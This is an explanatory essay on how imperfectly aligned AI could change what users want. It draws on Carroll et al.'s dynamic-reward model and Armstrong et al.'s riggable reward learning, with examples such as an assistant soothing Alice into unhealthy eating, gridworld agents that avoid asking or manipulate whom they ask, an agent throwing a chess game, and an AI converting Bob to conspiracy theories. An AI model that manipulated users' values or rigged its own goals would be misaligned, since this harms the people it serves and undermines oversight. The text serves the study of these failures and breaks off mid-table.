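# How an Imperfectly Aligned AI Could Change What People Want

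## What does it mean for an AI to change what its principals want?

An AI system that serves people's wants can score well on its objective by changing the world to fit those wants, or by changing the wants until people are content with the world as it is. The second is a long-standing worry in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act on human intentions and values. It arises even for systems that are nearly right about values, because any score that depends on what people want can rise when their wants change.

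Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate this with a user named Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her be healthier and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. However, the assistant's training rewarded it for her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries leaves her more satisfied than constantly encouraging her to eat well. It therefore soothes her and goes along with her unhealthy eating as this becomes routine. Alice ends up sincerely satisfied, though she might have found this outcome horrifying when she made the original request.

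### The world, beliefs and wants

The assistant changed Alice's wants, so that she stopped giving health any weight in her choices. It could instead have changed her world, for instance by finding healthy meals that she enjoys and having them delivered. It could also have changed her beliefs, either honestly, by explaining her blood tests, or dishonestly, by telling her that fries do no harm.

In practice, it is hard to tell whether an assistant has changed a person's beliefs or her wants. After the assistant soothes Alice, for example, she might think she is in no danger, or she might no longer care. One check is to give her the facts. If she goes back to salad, the assistant had changed a belief, and if she still doesn't care, it had changed a want.

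Most AI training includes no such check. Carroll and colleagues point out that methods for learning what people want from their behaviour pick up biases, moods and mistakes along with preferences. Such a method may infer that people prefer clickbait because they click on it, or that a weak chess player is trying to lose. They therefore use the term "cognitive state" for everything that affects how a person would rate an outcome. They are reluctant to count every change in cognitive state as a change in wants. Doing so seems strange to them when only a belief has changed, and debatable when someone turns down breakfast after just eating one. But a system that cannot distinguish these changes from changes in wants will treat them all the same way.

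What a person wants includes both preferences and values. A preference is a want in a particular choice, such as salad over a burger tonight. A value is a principle that guides many choices, such as the importance Alice gives to her health. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences out of values and reasons, so a list of preferences never fully captures the values behind it. Changing a value can do more damage than changing a preference because a value affects more choices. An assistant that talks Alice into a burger changes one dinner, while one that weakens her concern for her health changes what she eats, how she sleeps and whether she sees a doctor, even when she makes those choices without it.

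### How a person ends up inside the objective

Alice is one of the assistant's principals. In economics, a principal is someone, such as an employer, who needs someone else to act for them. An AI's principals are the people or organizations whose wants it ought to serve: a user like Alice, an operator (the company that runs the service) or the developer.

Developers usually express those wants as numbers. A reward function gives each outcome a number, higher for what someone wants more, and "utility function" is the economists' name for much the same thing. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every situation. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error: the system acts, receives reward, and the training procedure shifts its policy towards whatever earned more. The horizon is the number of future steps that count. With a horizon of H steps, the best policy is the one with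 the highest expected value of

R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … (H terms in all),

where s stands for the situation at each step, a for the AI's action, and R for the reward of getting from one situation to the next by that action. If the horizon is a single message, the assistant's score depends only on how Alice takes that message. If it is six months, the assistant can afford a first month of wearing down her resolve, because five easier months follow.

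The sum contains only one R, so it assumes that Alice would rate a burger in June exactly as she did in January. Carroll and colleagues challenge this assumption.

It also matters where R comes from. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell discusses AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. AlphaGo earns its reward by winning, and no move on the board can alter the code that decides who won. Nobody can write comparable code to decide whether an answer is helpful, so chatbot developers ask people instead. In training on human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, the developer fits a model that predicts their picks, and reinforcement learning then tunes the chatbot to score well on that model. The chatbot's answers can therefore inform, flatter or persuade the people whose picks shape its reward.

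Alice's assistant is a near miss, meaning a case where alignment is mostly right but fails through a small error. (In accident safety, the phrase means a harm that almost happened, but here the harm does happen.) Her future satisfaction is a sensible aim on most days. The error is that the objective counts the satisfaction of whoever Alice becomes, even if the assistant has changed what she wants.

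### Drift, incentives and side effects

Some AI researchers use "drift" for a change in the AI itself. The *Technical Report* (2025) on language-model agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, defines goal drift as an agent's tendency to stray over time from its instructed goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) told agents to maximise profit for a fictional hedge fund. Recent agents held to the goal well under pressure, but they often strayed after receiving the record of a weaker agent that had already done so. Goal drift is a separate problem from value drift, which here means a gradual change in what people want that comes from living with AI.

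*Boosting metacognition in entangled human-AI interaction to navigate cognitive-behavioral drift* (2026) describes drift in people as "a gradual, often unnoticed shift away from a baseline condition". The paper is concerned more with beliefs, confidence and behaviour than with values, but the description applies to values too. Drift can happen without anyone trying to cause it. A persuasive chatbot shifted people's moral values in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), but in *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) a conversation of at most ten minutes, with no persuasive direction, moved people's stated priorities towards personal concerns. That effect had receded by the next task, so it hardly counts as drift yet. It would take many such nudges, or more durable ones, to change someone's values.

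Utility-function modification is a narrower idea, in which an AI replaces what its principals want with something else because doing so scores higher on its objective. Suppose Alice had instead used an assistant whose developer rewarded it only for accurate answers to cooking questions. Its recipes lean on butter and cream, and after two years with it she cares less about her diet. Her values have drifted, but this isn't utility-function modification, because the change did nothing for the assistant's score. The change did raise the score of the assistant that soothed her. If the soothing also took two years, her case is both drift and utility-function modification, since drift describes how a person's values change and modification describes how the AI's objective benefits.

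This requires no plan or malice. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earned more reward. If soothing replies earned more, training strengthens them, whether or not anything in the system represents the idea of changing Alice.

Carroll and colleagues give a formal test for when an objective pushes towards influence. They start from an AI that does nothing at every step, and ask how the person's wants would have evolved in that case, since people change their minds without any help from machines. A policy influences the person if it makes some other course of wants more or less likely than it would have been under inaction. An objective creates an influence incentive if every one of its best policies influences the person. In symbols, with θ for the person's cognitive state at each step, π* for a best policy and π₀ for the policy of doing nothing:

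P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π*) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π₀) for every best policy π*.

The word "every" makes this condition demanding. If even one top-scoring policy leaves Alice's wants alone, there is no influence incentive. Training might still produce another top-scoring policy that changes what she wants. That change would be an influence side effect, meaning that the AI causes it but the objective does not reward it.

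The test is too loose in another respect. It also catches changes that don't themselves raise the AI's score but that every best policy causes, so a change can pass the test without being utility-function modification. A more precise question is whether the AI would score lower if it acted the same way but the person's wants had not changed. The cooking assistant would not, but the soothing assistant would, because Alice would be miserable after months of fast food if she still cared about her health.

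As Carroll and colleagues say, an influence incentive isn't necessarily bad. An effective therapy chatbot or teaching program will change how people think and what they care about, and that may be why they signed up.

The weakest part of the definition is probably the comparison with doing nothing. It is hard to say what Alice would have wanted without an assistant in a world where all her friends have one. Carroll and colleagues concede that the baseline is difficult to determine in practice. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) lets the baseline vary with the setting. In education, for example, the right comparison for a system's influence on a student might be a human tutor's influence.

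### Where the worry came from

In an early online post, *Optimisation in manipulating humans*, the researcher Stuart Armstrong observed that drugs, brain surgery or extreme enough propaganda can give people almost any set of values. If an AI has the task "satisfy human preferences" and can change those preferences by changing the humans, he argued, we should expect it to do so. In his sketch of the mechanism, the AI's instruction amounts to "for each possible goal, pursue it if the human agrees to it". The AI then does best if the human agrees to whichever goal is easiest to achieve.

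Armstrong also looked for a way to detect this manipulation. His idea was to rescale the numbers attached to the possible goals, so that different goals become easy to score highly on. An AI that cannot influence the human would behave as before, while a manipulative one would push the human towards a different goal. He then found a flaw in this test. Instead of turning the human into a fanatic for a particular goal, the AI can turn them into a yes-man who agrees to whatever it suggests. Because a yes-man suits almost any objective, rescaling the numbers would not reveal the manipulation.

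Russell brought this worry to general readers. He argues that an intelligent machine might deliberately modify human preferences "to make the preferences easier to satisfy". He gives the example of social media, where an algorithm that maximises clicks does best by changing users so that their clicks become more predictable. People with more extreme political views, he writes, tend to be more predictable. He blames such algorithms for the resurgence of fascism, among other things.

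The logic is sound as an account of what a click-maximising objective rewards, but much less secure as an account of what social media did to people. When Russell repeats the claim in a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he cites a *Wired* article he co-wrote and describes the political effect more weakly, as something that "may be contributing" to polarisation.

*Human Compatible* contains two remedies that are easy to confuse. One is for wireheading, in which a system seizes control of its own reward signal. When people provide the signal, this means controlling them. Russell proposes that machines treat the signal as a report about the real reward, not as the reward itself, so that faking the report only destroys information the machine needs. This would help if the assistant had bullied Alice into giving it five stars. It does not settle the case in which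 she really has come to want the burger, because her five stars are then an accurate report. Someone would first have to decide whether the real reward is what she wanted before or what she wants now.

Russell has a separate proposal for changed preferences, which he offers only as "one possible solution". He argues that forbidding machines to affect preferences at all is hopeless, because merely having a useful robot around will affect them. Machines could instead learn people's meta-preferences, meaning their views about which processes of preference change are acceptable. Someone might welcome whatever comes of travelling widely, joining a community that argues about morals, or spending time alone in thought, without knowing in advance how their preferences will change. Russell specifies processes rather than results because a person who says she wants to want less cake already prefers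 a future with less cake, but lacks the ability to act on that preference.

Under this proposal, Alice could have told her assistant that steady reassurance from a machine was not an acceptable way to change her mind about food. That would have helped, unless the assistant then changed her view of reassurance too. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* still lists, among the open research problems, how to ensure that AI systems have no incentive to change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

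Carroll and colleagues have since proved that, under certain conditions, such incentives must arise once the horizon is long enough. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) traces AI's influence on preferences from recommender systems to AI assistants, and cites a 2026 argument by Kanwal and Tran that alignment itself is a problem of "regulating how AI systems influence the evolution of human preferences".

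## Why would an AI built to satisfy people change them instead?

In *Optimisation in manipulating humans*, Armstrong treats the instruction "satisfy human preferences" as a sum with one term for each utility function u that a person might agree to. Write I for a switch that equals 1 if the human agrees to a given utility function and 0 if not. The AI's score is then

I₁ × u₁ + I₂ × u₂ + I₃ × u₃ + …

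This looks like a reasonable way to build a helpful AI. If Alice, the user with health problems, agrees to only one utility function, every other term drops out, and the AI's score depends only on how well it gives her what she agreed to.

Suppose the sum for Alice's assistant has two terms, health and comfort. With made-up numbers, the assistant could score at most 3 points on health over six months, because eating well is hard for her, and 8 on comfort, because fries are easy to order. If Alice agrees to health and the assistant can't change her mind, it scores highest by helping her eat well, for 3 points. If it can change her mind, it scores higher by getting her to agree to comfort, even if persuading her uses up 4 of the 8 points. Her health will suffer, but the score won't reflect that, because only the health term measures it, and that term counts for nothing once she stops agreeing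 to it.

The assistant's choice of comfort depends on how someone happened to write down the scores. Dividing every comfort score by four lowers the maximum from 8 to 2. An assistant that can't affect Alice's wants behaves as before, because the best way to pursue comfort is the same on both scales. But an assistant that can affect them now does best if Alice wants health, which earns 3 points, while comfort earns at most 2. If she initially preferred comfort, it would push her towards salad. Subtracting 6 from every comfort score would have the same effect.

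Dividing is harmless only if the assistant knows Alice's answer before it acts. If it has to buy the week's groceries first, the sizes of the numbers affect how it hedges, even though it has no power over her. Subtracting a constant doesn't cause this problem.

### Fanatics and yes-men

Armstrong proposes using this sensitivity to test for manipulation, by varying the scaling and seeing whether the people change. The test works if the assistant turns Alice into a fanatic, because she becomes a comfort fanatic under the original numbers and a health fanatic under the rescaled ones.

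The test fails if the assistant instead turns Alice into someone who agrees to whatever it proposes. Under the original numbers, it proposes comfort and she agrees. Under the rescaled numbers, it proposes health and she agrees. Her values are the same in both cases, since all she has left is a habit of agreeing. Comparing the two Alices therefore shows no difference, and the assistant passes as honest, although it has changed her more thoroughly than either of the assistants that made her a fanatic.

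A yes-man is also easier to redirect than a fanatic. If a new drug made health easy to achieve, an assistant would have to convert a comfort fanatic again to want health, but it would only have to make a new suggestion to a yes-man. Whether an AI would prefer the yes-man depends on how hard each is to produce, which the argument doesn't establish.

*Rationalising humans* models another possible outcome, in which an AI may accept a person's existing goal but still gain by altering the person, because people pursue their goals imperfectly. The AI does better if it turns them into efficient maximisers, by surgery if necessary. Alice, for example, would still care about her health but would lose everything that competes with that concern, including any enjoyment of a birthday cake.

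In all these cases, the AI judges a change in its goal by what it will gain from the change. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes a conflict between learning new values and following current ones. An agent that follows its current values has a reason to manipulate the process that will give it new ones.

### When does learning a goal become choosing one?

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) made this precise in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. They consider an AI that learns its reward function while acting on it. They define a learning process as any rule that takes the complete history of the AI's actions and observations and assigns a probability to each possible reward function. This probability is written P(R | h, ρ), where R is a reward function, h a complete history and ρ the learning process.

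The definition is deliberately loose, because a process can look like learning without being learning. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post that introduced the paper, gives the example of a coin that someone has flipped and left on a rock. An AI starts at 50-50 between heads and tails, looks at the coin an hour later and updates on what it sees. This looks like ordinary learning, but if the AI can turn the coin over before it looks, the same rule lets it choose what it will "learn".

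To rule this out, Armstrong and colleagues look at the reward function that the AI should expect to end up with. For each history, they average the possible reward functions, weighted by their probabilities:

e(h) = Σ P(R | h, ρ) × R, summed over all R.

They then average e(h) over the histories that might follow from a policy π, given the AI's prior ξ, which is its initial set of probabilities about what the world is like:

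Σ P(h | π, ξ) × e(h), summed over all h.

The process is **unriggable** if this result is the same for every policy, both at the start and from any later point in the history, and **riggable** if some policy changes it. With an unriggable process, the AI can expect to become more certain about its goal, but not in a direction of its choosing. The process is unriggable if the AI can only look at the coin or leave it alone, but riggable if it can also turn the coin to heads.

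A process is **uninfluenceable** if the goal depends only on facts about the world that the AI's actions don't affect. Formally, there has to be some rule η that assigns probabilities to reward functions for each possible world μ, such that

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h, ξ), summed over all μ.

The AI's actions appear on the right-hand side only through P(μ | h, ξ), its estimate of which world it is in. The AI can use them to learn about the goal but not to change it. Every uninfluenceable process is therefore unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced.

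### The child and the parents

The paper's running example is a child deciding between two careers. Banking gives a reward of 10 and medicine gives 1, meaning that the banker's reward function is easier to satisfy. The child asks one parent and takes the answer as final. Whether this counts as learning depends on what the child expects the parents to say.

Suppose first that the parents agree, and that the child thinks they are equally likely to favour banking or medicine. The child then learns the same fact about the world from either parent. The process is uninfluenceable, and the child's expected reward is 5.5 (half of 10 plus half of 1) whichever parent the child asks.

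Now suppose the mother will certainly answer "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who asks the mother becomes a banker and gets 10, and one who asks the father becomes a doctor and gets 1. The child can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask, so the process is riggable. Armstrong and colleagues remark that it isn't really a learning process.

Alice's case has this structure if we replace the two parents with Alice at two different times. She would choose health if asked today, but comfort if asked after six months of soothing. An assistant that treats her answer as final can determine that answer by choosing when to ask and what to do before then. Unlike the child, it has to change Alice's preference to get the second answer, but the calculation is otherwise the same.

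The remaining case is harder to classify. Suppose the child gives equal probability to all four combinations: both parents say banker, both say doctor, or they disagree in one way or the other. Whichever parent the child asks, the chance of hearing "banker" is one half, so the process is unriggable. But it isn't uninfluenceable. In the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", asking the mother makes banking the right career, while asking the father makes it medicine. No fact about that world settles which career is right, because the answer depends on which parent the child asks.

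This kind of unriggability depends on the robot's ignorance. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* illustrates this with a child, here a robot, that finds a parent's diary. If the diary shows that the mother will answer "banker", asking her is now worth 10 for certain, while asking the father is still worth 5.5, so the process has become riggable. In the case where the parents agree, a diary doesn't make the process riggable, because it changes what the robot expects from both of them equally. Similarly, an AI assistant that at first can't predict which approach will bring which answer may become able to as it learns about its user.

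### Losing at chess on purpose

An AI can do serious damage even when its possible rewards remain equally likely. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin flip decides which side an agent plays in a chess game. On heads, it plays white and gets a reward of 1 if white wins. On tails, it plays black and gets a reward of 1 if black wins. Before the flip, the agent can swap the rewards without swapping the sides.

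The swap doesn't rig anything, because the chance that the agent ends up with the reward for a white victory is one half either way. But after the swap, an agent that plays white earns its point if black wins, and losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning. So the agent swaps and then loses on purpose. The process passed the test for unriggability, yet it produced an agent that tries to lose instead of the chess player the designers wanted.

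The test is flawed because it measures only how likely each goal is overall, not which goal goes with which circumstances. *Rigged reward learning* gives a milder household example. A robot's owner will come home in an hour and set a switch to "tidy" or "cook" with equal probability. If cooking earns more reward, a robot that sets the switch to "cook" has rigged the process. If the robot instead sets the switch at random, the odds are still 50-50, but it gains an extra hour of work and the owner loses any say in the matter.

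Despite such cases, Armstrong and colleagues prove that the two properties are partly equivalent. If the set of possible worlds is large enough, then for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward functions, and therefore the same best behaviour. The post with the diary illustrates this with a ghost that has its own opinion about the robot's career and possesses whichever parent the robot asks. The robot sees the same answers with the same probabilities as before, but now it is learning a fact, the ghost's opinion.

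The equivalence can require strange worlds and goals. Without the ghost, one construction for the four equally likely combinations gives the child the reward function 1.5 × banker − 0.5 × doctor in the world where both parents say "banker", and an even mixture of the two rewards in the worlds where they disagree. These functions have the correct averages. For instance, if the mother says "banker", the father is equally likely to agree or disagree, and the mean of the two resulting functions is exactly the banker's reward. But neither parent suggested that success in medicine should count against the child. A process can thus be mathematically equivalent to learning a fact even if the fact isn't anything people care about.

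### Accepting less of everything

A riggable process can lead an AI to choose something worse under every goal it might have. In the earlier example, where the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", suppose asking the mother also carries a penalty of 1, which applies to both careers.

| | If banking is the goal | If medicine is the goal | What the child collects |
|---|---|---|---|
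| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | 9 (as a banker) |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | 1 (as a doctor) |

Asking the father is better by one point under either goal, but the child asks the mother because it compares a 9 on the banker's scale with a 1 on the doctor's. Similarly, an assistant might accept something bad for both Alice's health and her comfort, such as months of needless worry, if that were necessary to get her to the easier goal.

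Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. One policy does this relative to another if all its possible outcomes are worse than all of the other's, according to every reward function the process could produce. Such a policy is never the best one under an unriggable process, because the AI's actions can't shift the average goal, and a policy that does worse by every goal also does worse by the average.

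Their theorem states that a process is riggable *if and only if* some relabelling of its reward functions makes the AI sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling attaches different rewards to the same answers and leaves alone the way in which actions lead to answers. (It must also be affine, which means that it turns a weighted mixture of two reward functions into the same mixture of their replacements.)

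The proof constructs such a relabelling. If a process is riggable, then at some point two actions, a and b, lead to different goals on average. Call those goals G and H. Relabel them so that they pay as follows:

| | Paid after action a | Paid after action b |
|---|---|---|
| Goal G | 1 | 2 |
| Goal H | −1 | 0 |

Action a leads to goal G and so receives a reward of 1, while action b leads to goal H and receives 0. The best policy is to choose a, even though b would receive a higher reward than a under either goal.

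The theorem does not imply that every riggable AI will behave this badly. An assistant might behave well if the easiest thing for Alice to want happened to be what she already wanted. But its good behaviour would then depend on the particular reward values, and changing them could undo it. The theorem thus keeps part of Armstrong's failed test, which also looked for trouble by changing the numbers attached to goals. The newer approach can handle yes-men because it examines how the AI's actions affect its final goal and doesn't consider the person's character. If an AI can get a yes-man to endorse either of two goals, its process is riggable by definition.

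### What the agents did in a gridworld

To see these problems in code, Armstrong and colleagues built a version of the parent example on a grid of twelve squares. The agent starts with the father one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. A pile of money, worth 10 to a banker, is one square to the north, and a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, is one square to the south. Each turn subtracts 0.1 from the agent's reward. When the agent first enters a parent's square, that parent tells it what its career should be. Until it asks a parent, the agent stays at 50-50 between the two careers.

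The agents learned through Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of how much each action is worth in each situation. Training was repeated 1,000 times for each setup. The experiment needed a standard of correctness, so the mother is right by stipulation. For comparison, the experiment included a repaired agent whose goal is whatever the mother would say, whether or not it asks her.

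| What the parents would say | What the standard agent learned to do | Its reward by its own count | Its reward by the mother's answer | Reward of the repaired agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Walk to the mother, then back for the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Ask nobody and take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Ask the father and obey him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
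| Both agree, on either career with equal probability | Ask the father and obey him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first of these setups, the standard agent asks the mother a pointless question, since her answer is never in doubt. The money is one step away, but under the rule the agent gets full credit for banking only if its history includes her answer. It therefore takes five turns to reach the money, while the repaired agent takes one. The loss is small, at 0.4, but going straight north would have been better for both a banker and a doctor.

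When both parents would say "doctor", the agent refuses to ask. Visiting the father and then fetching the stethoscope would earn it only 0.7. If it asks nobody, the money still counts at half its value as a banker's reward, so taking it earns 5 minus 0.1 for the step, or 4.9. By the mother's standard, the money is worthless and the agent has only lost the 0.1. This failure is the most worrying of the set because, from the outside, it would be hard to tell from an AI that hadn't got round to asking.

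*Cake or death* describes a similar trap. An agent thinks it equally likely that it should value cake or death, and it can produce cake worth 1 or death worth 3. If it asks the programmer and does as it is told, it expects (1 + 3)/2 = 2. If it doesn't ask, its best option is to produce death, which has a one-half chance of being right, for an expected value of 1.5. So an agent that can't predict the answer will ask. But if it has worked out that the programmer will say "cake", asking is worth only 1 and not asking is still worth 1.5, so it has a reason not to ask.

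Careful procedures can fail in the same way. *Learning and manipulating learning* borrows the riddle of two guards, one of whom always lies, and has an AI use them to find out whether humans prefer cake or death. If the AI questions a guard at random and takes the answer as the truth, the process is genuine learning, although it may well learn the wrong thing. If it first works out which guard is honest and then asks him, the process is riggable. Once the AI has identified the honest guard, it may already know that he will say "cake". If death is easier to produce, the AI does better to leave without asking, or to take control of the guard and force him to say "death".

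With all four combinations equally likely, the agent in the grid does ask, but it asks the father because he is nearer. By its own count it earns 9.7 half the time and 0.7 the other half, averaging 5.2. When the parents disagree, though, it has followed the wrong one and actually earns −0.3, so its true average is 2.45. The repaired agent makes the longer trip to the mother and averages 5.0. The standard agent obeys the wrong person because reaching the mother would take two more steps. It can't push its goal towards banking here, and it isn't trying to avoid information.

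These results bear on the popular idea in AI safety that an AI unsure of people's preferences will defer to them to learn more. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two reasons why it might not. The AI might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not learn what people actually prefer. The agent that won't ask illustrates the first problem, and the agent that asks the father illustrates the second.

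### From a toy model to real systems

The gridworld shows that these failures can arise under very simple conditions. Neither reward function refers to manipulation, and each would be harmless on its own. The failures came from combining a nearly sensible rule, "do what your parents tell you", with trial and error in a world of 36 states (twelve squares, each with three possible states of belief about the goal).

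The model can't show how often such failures occur in practice. The authors chose the rewards of 10 and 1, and if both careers gave the same reward, the agent would have no reason to steer towards either one. The paper also assumes that the agent knows how its actions affect what it will learn, whereas a chatbot would need to predict people's reactions or discover the behaviour by chance in training. Finally, nobody in the grid changes their mind, because the parents' answers are fixed and the agent only chooses whom to ask.

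A learning algorithm can also find the best policy in a small problem, but it may not in a large one. *Reward is not the optimization target* discusses theorems that guarantee the algorithm will find the best policy under particular conditions, such as when it keeps a table of values for every state and updates it until the values settle. Developers don't train language models this way, so an argument about what the best policy would do is only indirect evidence about what a trained model does.

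The timing of training matters too. The paper is about agents that learn a goal while pursuing it, but according to the paper, developers typically separate the learning from the pursuit. If a company tunes its chatbot on comparisons people have already made, the chatbot can't alter them. It can affect later comparisons if the company gathers new ratings from people who have been using it.

Rigging is easier for a chatbot because it can say anything. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that guards the private part of an online forum and earns a reward for admitting users who know the password. If the bot can only check passwords or send one fixed message asking for them, it can't rig the process. Once it can send any message, its best policy is to tell every user the password and let them all in. Nobody changed the goal or the reward, and the designer might have considered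 the new ability a minor upgrade.

Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process that people can modify while it runs will "almost certainly be riggable". To make a process uninfluenceable, developers have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". This is awkward because they generally want to be able to correct a system when they discover they specified its goal badly.

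Making the learning process uninfluenceable may also not be enough. A comment below *Learning and manipulating learning* describes an AI whose fixed goal is to make its teacher smile. Its learning process is uninfluenceable because nothing it does can change that goal, but it still has every reason to give the teacher a drug that causes smiling. The commenter therefore thinks the paper's mathematical approach is probably a dead end. That seems too harsh, since the definitions do identify one way an AI can come to gain by changing people. But the objection applies to Alice's original assistant, which changed her even though its training rewarded only her future satisfaction and so gave it no goal to rig.

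The boundary between these two routes depends partly on how one describes the system. Armstrong and colleagues show that a learning process can always be rewritten as a single fixed reward function that weights each possible goal by its probability given the history. The system behaves identically under either description, but the rewritten function doesn't show whether the original process was riggable. Anyone applying their test must therefore first specify which part of the system is its goal and which part is evidence about that goal.

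Someone must also decide whose answer is correct. The figure of 2.45 depends on the choice to treat the mother as right. With the father treated as right, the agent that asked him would have earned the full 5.2. If the two parents stand for Alice in January and Alice in June, the mathematics gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

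## Which of a person's wants should count when an AI can change them?

If Alice wants health in January and comfort in June, an AI that serves her wants has to serve her January wants, her June wants, or some mixture. Carroll and colleagues study this choice with a model in which the AI can change a person's wants.

Their model, the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, replaces the single reward function of ordinary reinforcement learning with a separate one, R_θ, for each cognitive state θ that the person might be in. The AI's action a affects the person's next cognitive state as well as the next situation s, with probabilities

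P(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ).

Each reward function rates everything that might happen, including what happens while the person is in a different state. January's Alice can therefore rate a burger that June's Alice eats, and the two may disagree about it. The model assumes that the AI knows all of these reward functions and how its actions move a person from one to another. No real system knows this much, but because the difficulties arise even under this assumption, better information about the person wouldn't remove them.

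### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The model's main example is Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, the AI can push conspiracy theories at him or do nothing. A push makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his old self by the next step. His ratings depend on which Bob is giving them:

| | AI does nothing | AI pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Old Bob | +10 | −100 |
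| Converted Bob | −100 | +100 |

Before his conversion, Bob doesn't want the AI to push conspiracy theories, even at times when he would believe them. Afterward, he wants the AI to push them, even at times when he would have stopped believing.

Over three steps, doing nothing totals +30 by old Bob's ratings and −300 by converted Bob's. Pushing at every step totals −300 by old Bob's ratings and +300 by converted Bob's. Carroll and colleagues call such a setting **normatively ambiguous**, meaning no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. Under this definition, converted Bob's ratings count even if the AI never converts him.

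A person's wants can change without creating ambiguity. Someone who goes from mildly liking jazz to loving it may want the same music from an AI throughout, so one policy suits both versions of the person. But when a setting is ambiguous, no policy is best until someone decides which version's ratings apply at each step.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight targets, or ways to decide which of a person's wants count. Existing training methods come closest to the three that use the person's wants at each moment, at the end, or at the start. Most of the other five are meant to limit the AI's influence.

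### Wants at each moment

A recommender system that maximises clicks over time gets each click from the user as he is when he clicks. Its target is therefore close to

R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … (H terms in all),

where the subscript on R changes along with the person. This seems fair, because whoever lives through a moment gets to rate it.

If the AI keeps pushing, old Bob rates the first push at −100 and converted Bob rates each later one at +100. Over H steps the total is −100 + 100(H − 1), or 100H − 200. Doing nothing scores 10H. Pushing scores higher when 100H − 200 > 10H, or when H is greater than about 2.2.

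| Steps | Always push | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

From three steps on, the AI does best by converting Bob, although he would have refused. (How the horizon affects such incentives in general is a larger subject.)

If the numbers are right, Bob spends most of his time happy with the result. Carroll and colleagues argue that this justifies pushing him only if ratings can be added up across time and a point from old Bob is worth the same as a point from converted Bob. Philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions.

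Exaggeration is also a problem. Old Bob would have to rate the first push below −800 to stop the AI from converting him over ten steps. But if he may adjust his ratings to get his way, so may converted Bob, and each can always give a more extreme rating than the other.

Another suggestion is to treat Bob's cognitive state as part of the situation, so that a single reward function can cover everything, but whoever writes that function still has to decide which Bob's ratings go into it. Carroll and colleagues prove that once someone has chosen a target, an ordinary model with one reward function can always reproduce it, though the description of the situation may have to include the whole history.

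### Wants at the end

People often judge an experience more accurately in hindsight, which is a reason to let the person at the end rate everything before it. This target uses R_θH at every step. Training on human feedback resembles this target because people rate a chatbot's answers only after reading them, when flattery, an authoritative tone or a convenient omission may already have swayed them.

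The resemblance is loose because raters usually judge single answers rather than months of conversation. Carroll and colleagues note that the same training also resembles optimizing over a horizon of one step.

With this target, converting Bob scores higher than doing nothing after a single step. One push turns him into someone who rates that push at +100, while doing nothing scores only +10. Over three steps, the totals are 300 and 30. Under the moment target, the AI had to make up for old Bob's objection to the first push. Here the sum leaves out that objection because it counts only what Bob wants at the end.

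The target still has some appeal. A piano student who complains about scales every week may be grateful at eighteen that her teacher insisted on them, and a system that counted only her complaints would have stopped the lessons. But later gratitude can result from either a good education or a successful conversion.

### Wants at the start

A developer worried about an AI changing what people want could record their wants before the AI influences them and use that record throughout. This happens if the developer first learns a person's initial reward function, R_θ₀, and then trains an AI to maximise it at every step of long interactions.

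Like ordinary training on human feedback, this method may use a fixed reward model, but its model represents what someone wanted before the conversation rather than how they judged an answer after reading it.

This works for old Bob, who rates every push at −100, so the AI does nothing. But suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer records his wants. Then the best policy is to push at every step. If Bob returns to his old self and objects, a push still scores +100 under the recorded ratings, so the AI pushes him back. This is lock-in, which means fixing someone's present wants so that later changes of mind are prevented or ignored.

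Recording Bob's wants every month might not help, because the AI would have kept him a conspiracy theorist and he would give the same ratings. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar risk for therapy chatbots. If a user endorses unhealthy thought patterns when the developer learns his preferences, the chatbot may encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

Serving a person's original wants can also destroy those wants. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Derek, a character they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he does nothing about it. An AI assistant could motivate him, but once he lives as a poet, he loses the ambition, dislikes the life, and rates each step of it at −10. Because the target uses only his original ratings,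 the assistant still does best by making him a poet and keeping him one.

A second example, which they admit is less plausible, gives ratings by both the original and the new wants. Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An assistant can therefore get him to drink two by making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. By his original wants, this removes the shortfall and raises the rating from −1 to 0. By his new wants, he is still one unit short and is now also worried, so the rating is −5.

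The three targets recommend the following for Bob and Derek:

| Target | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|
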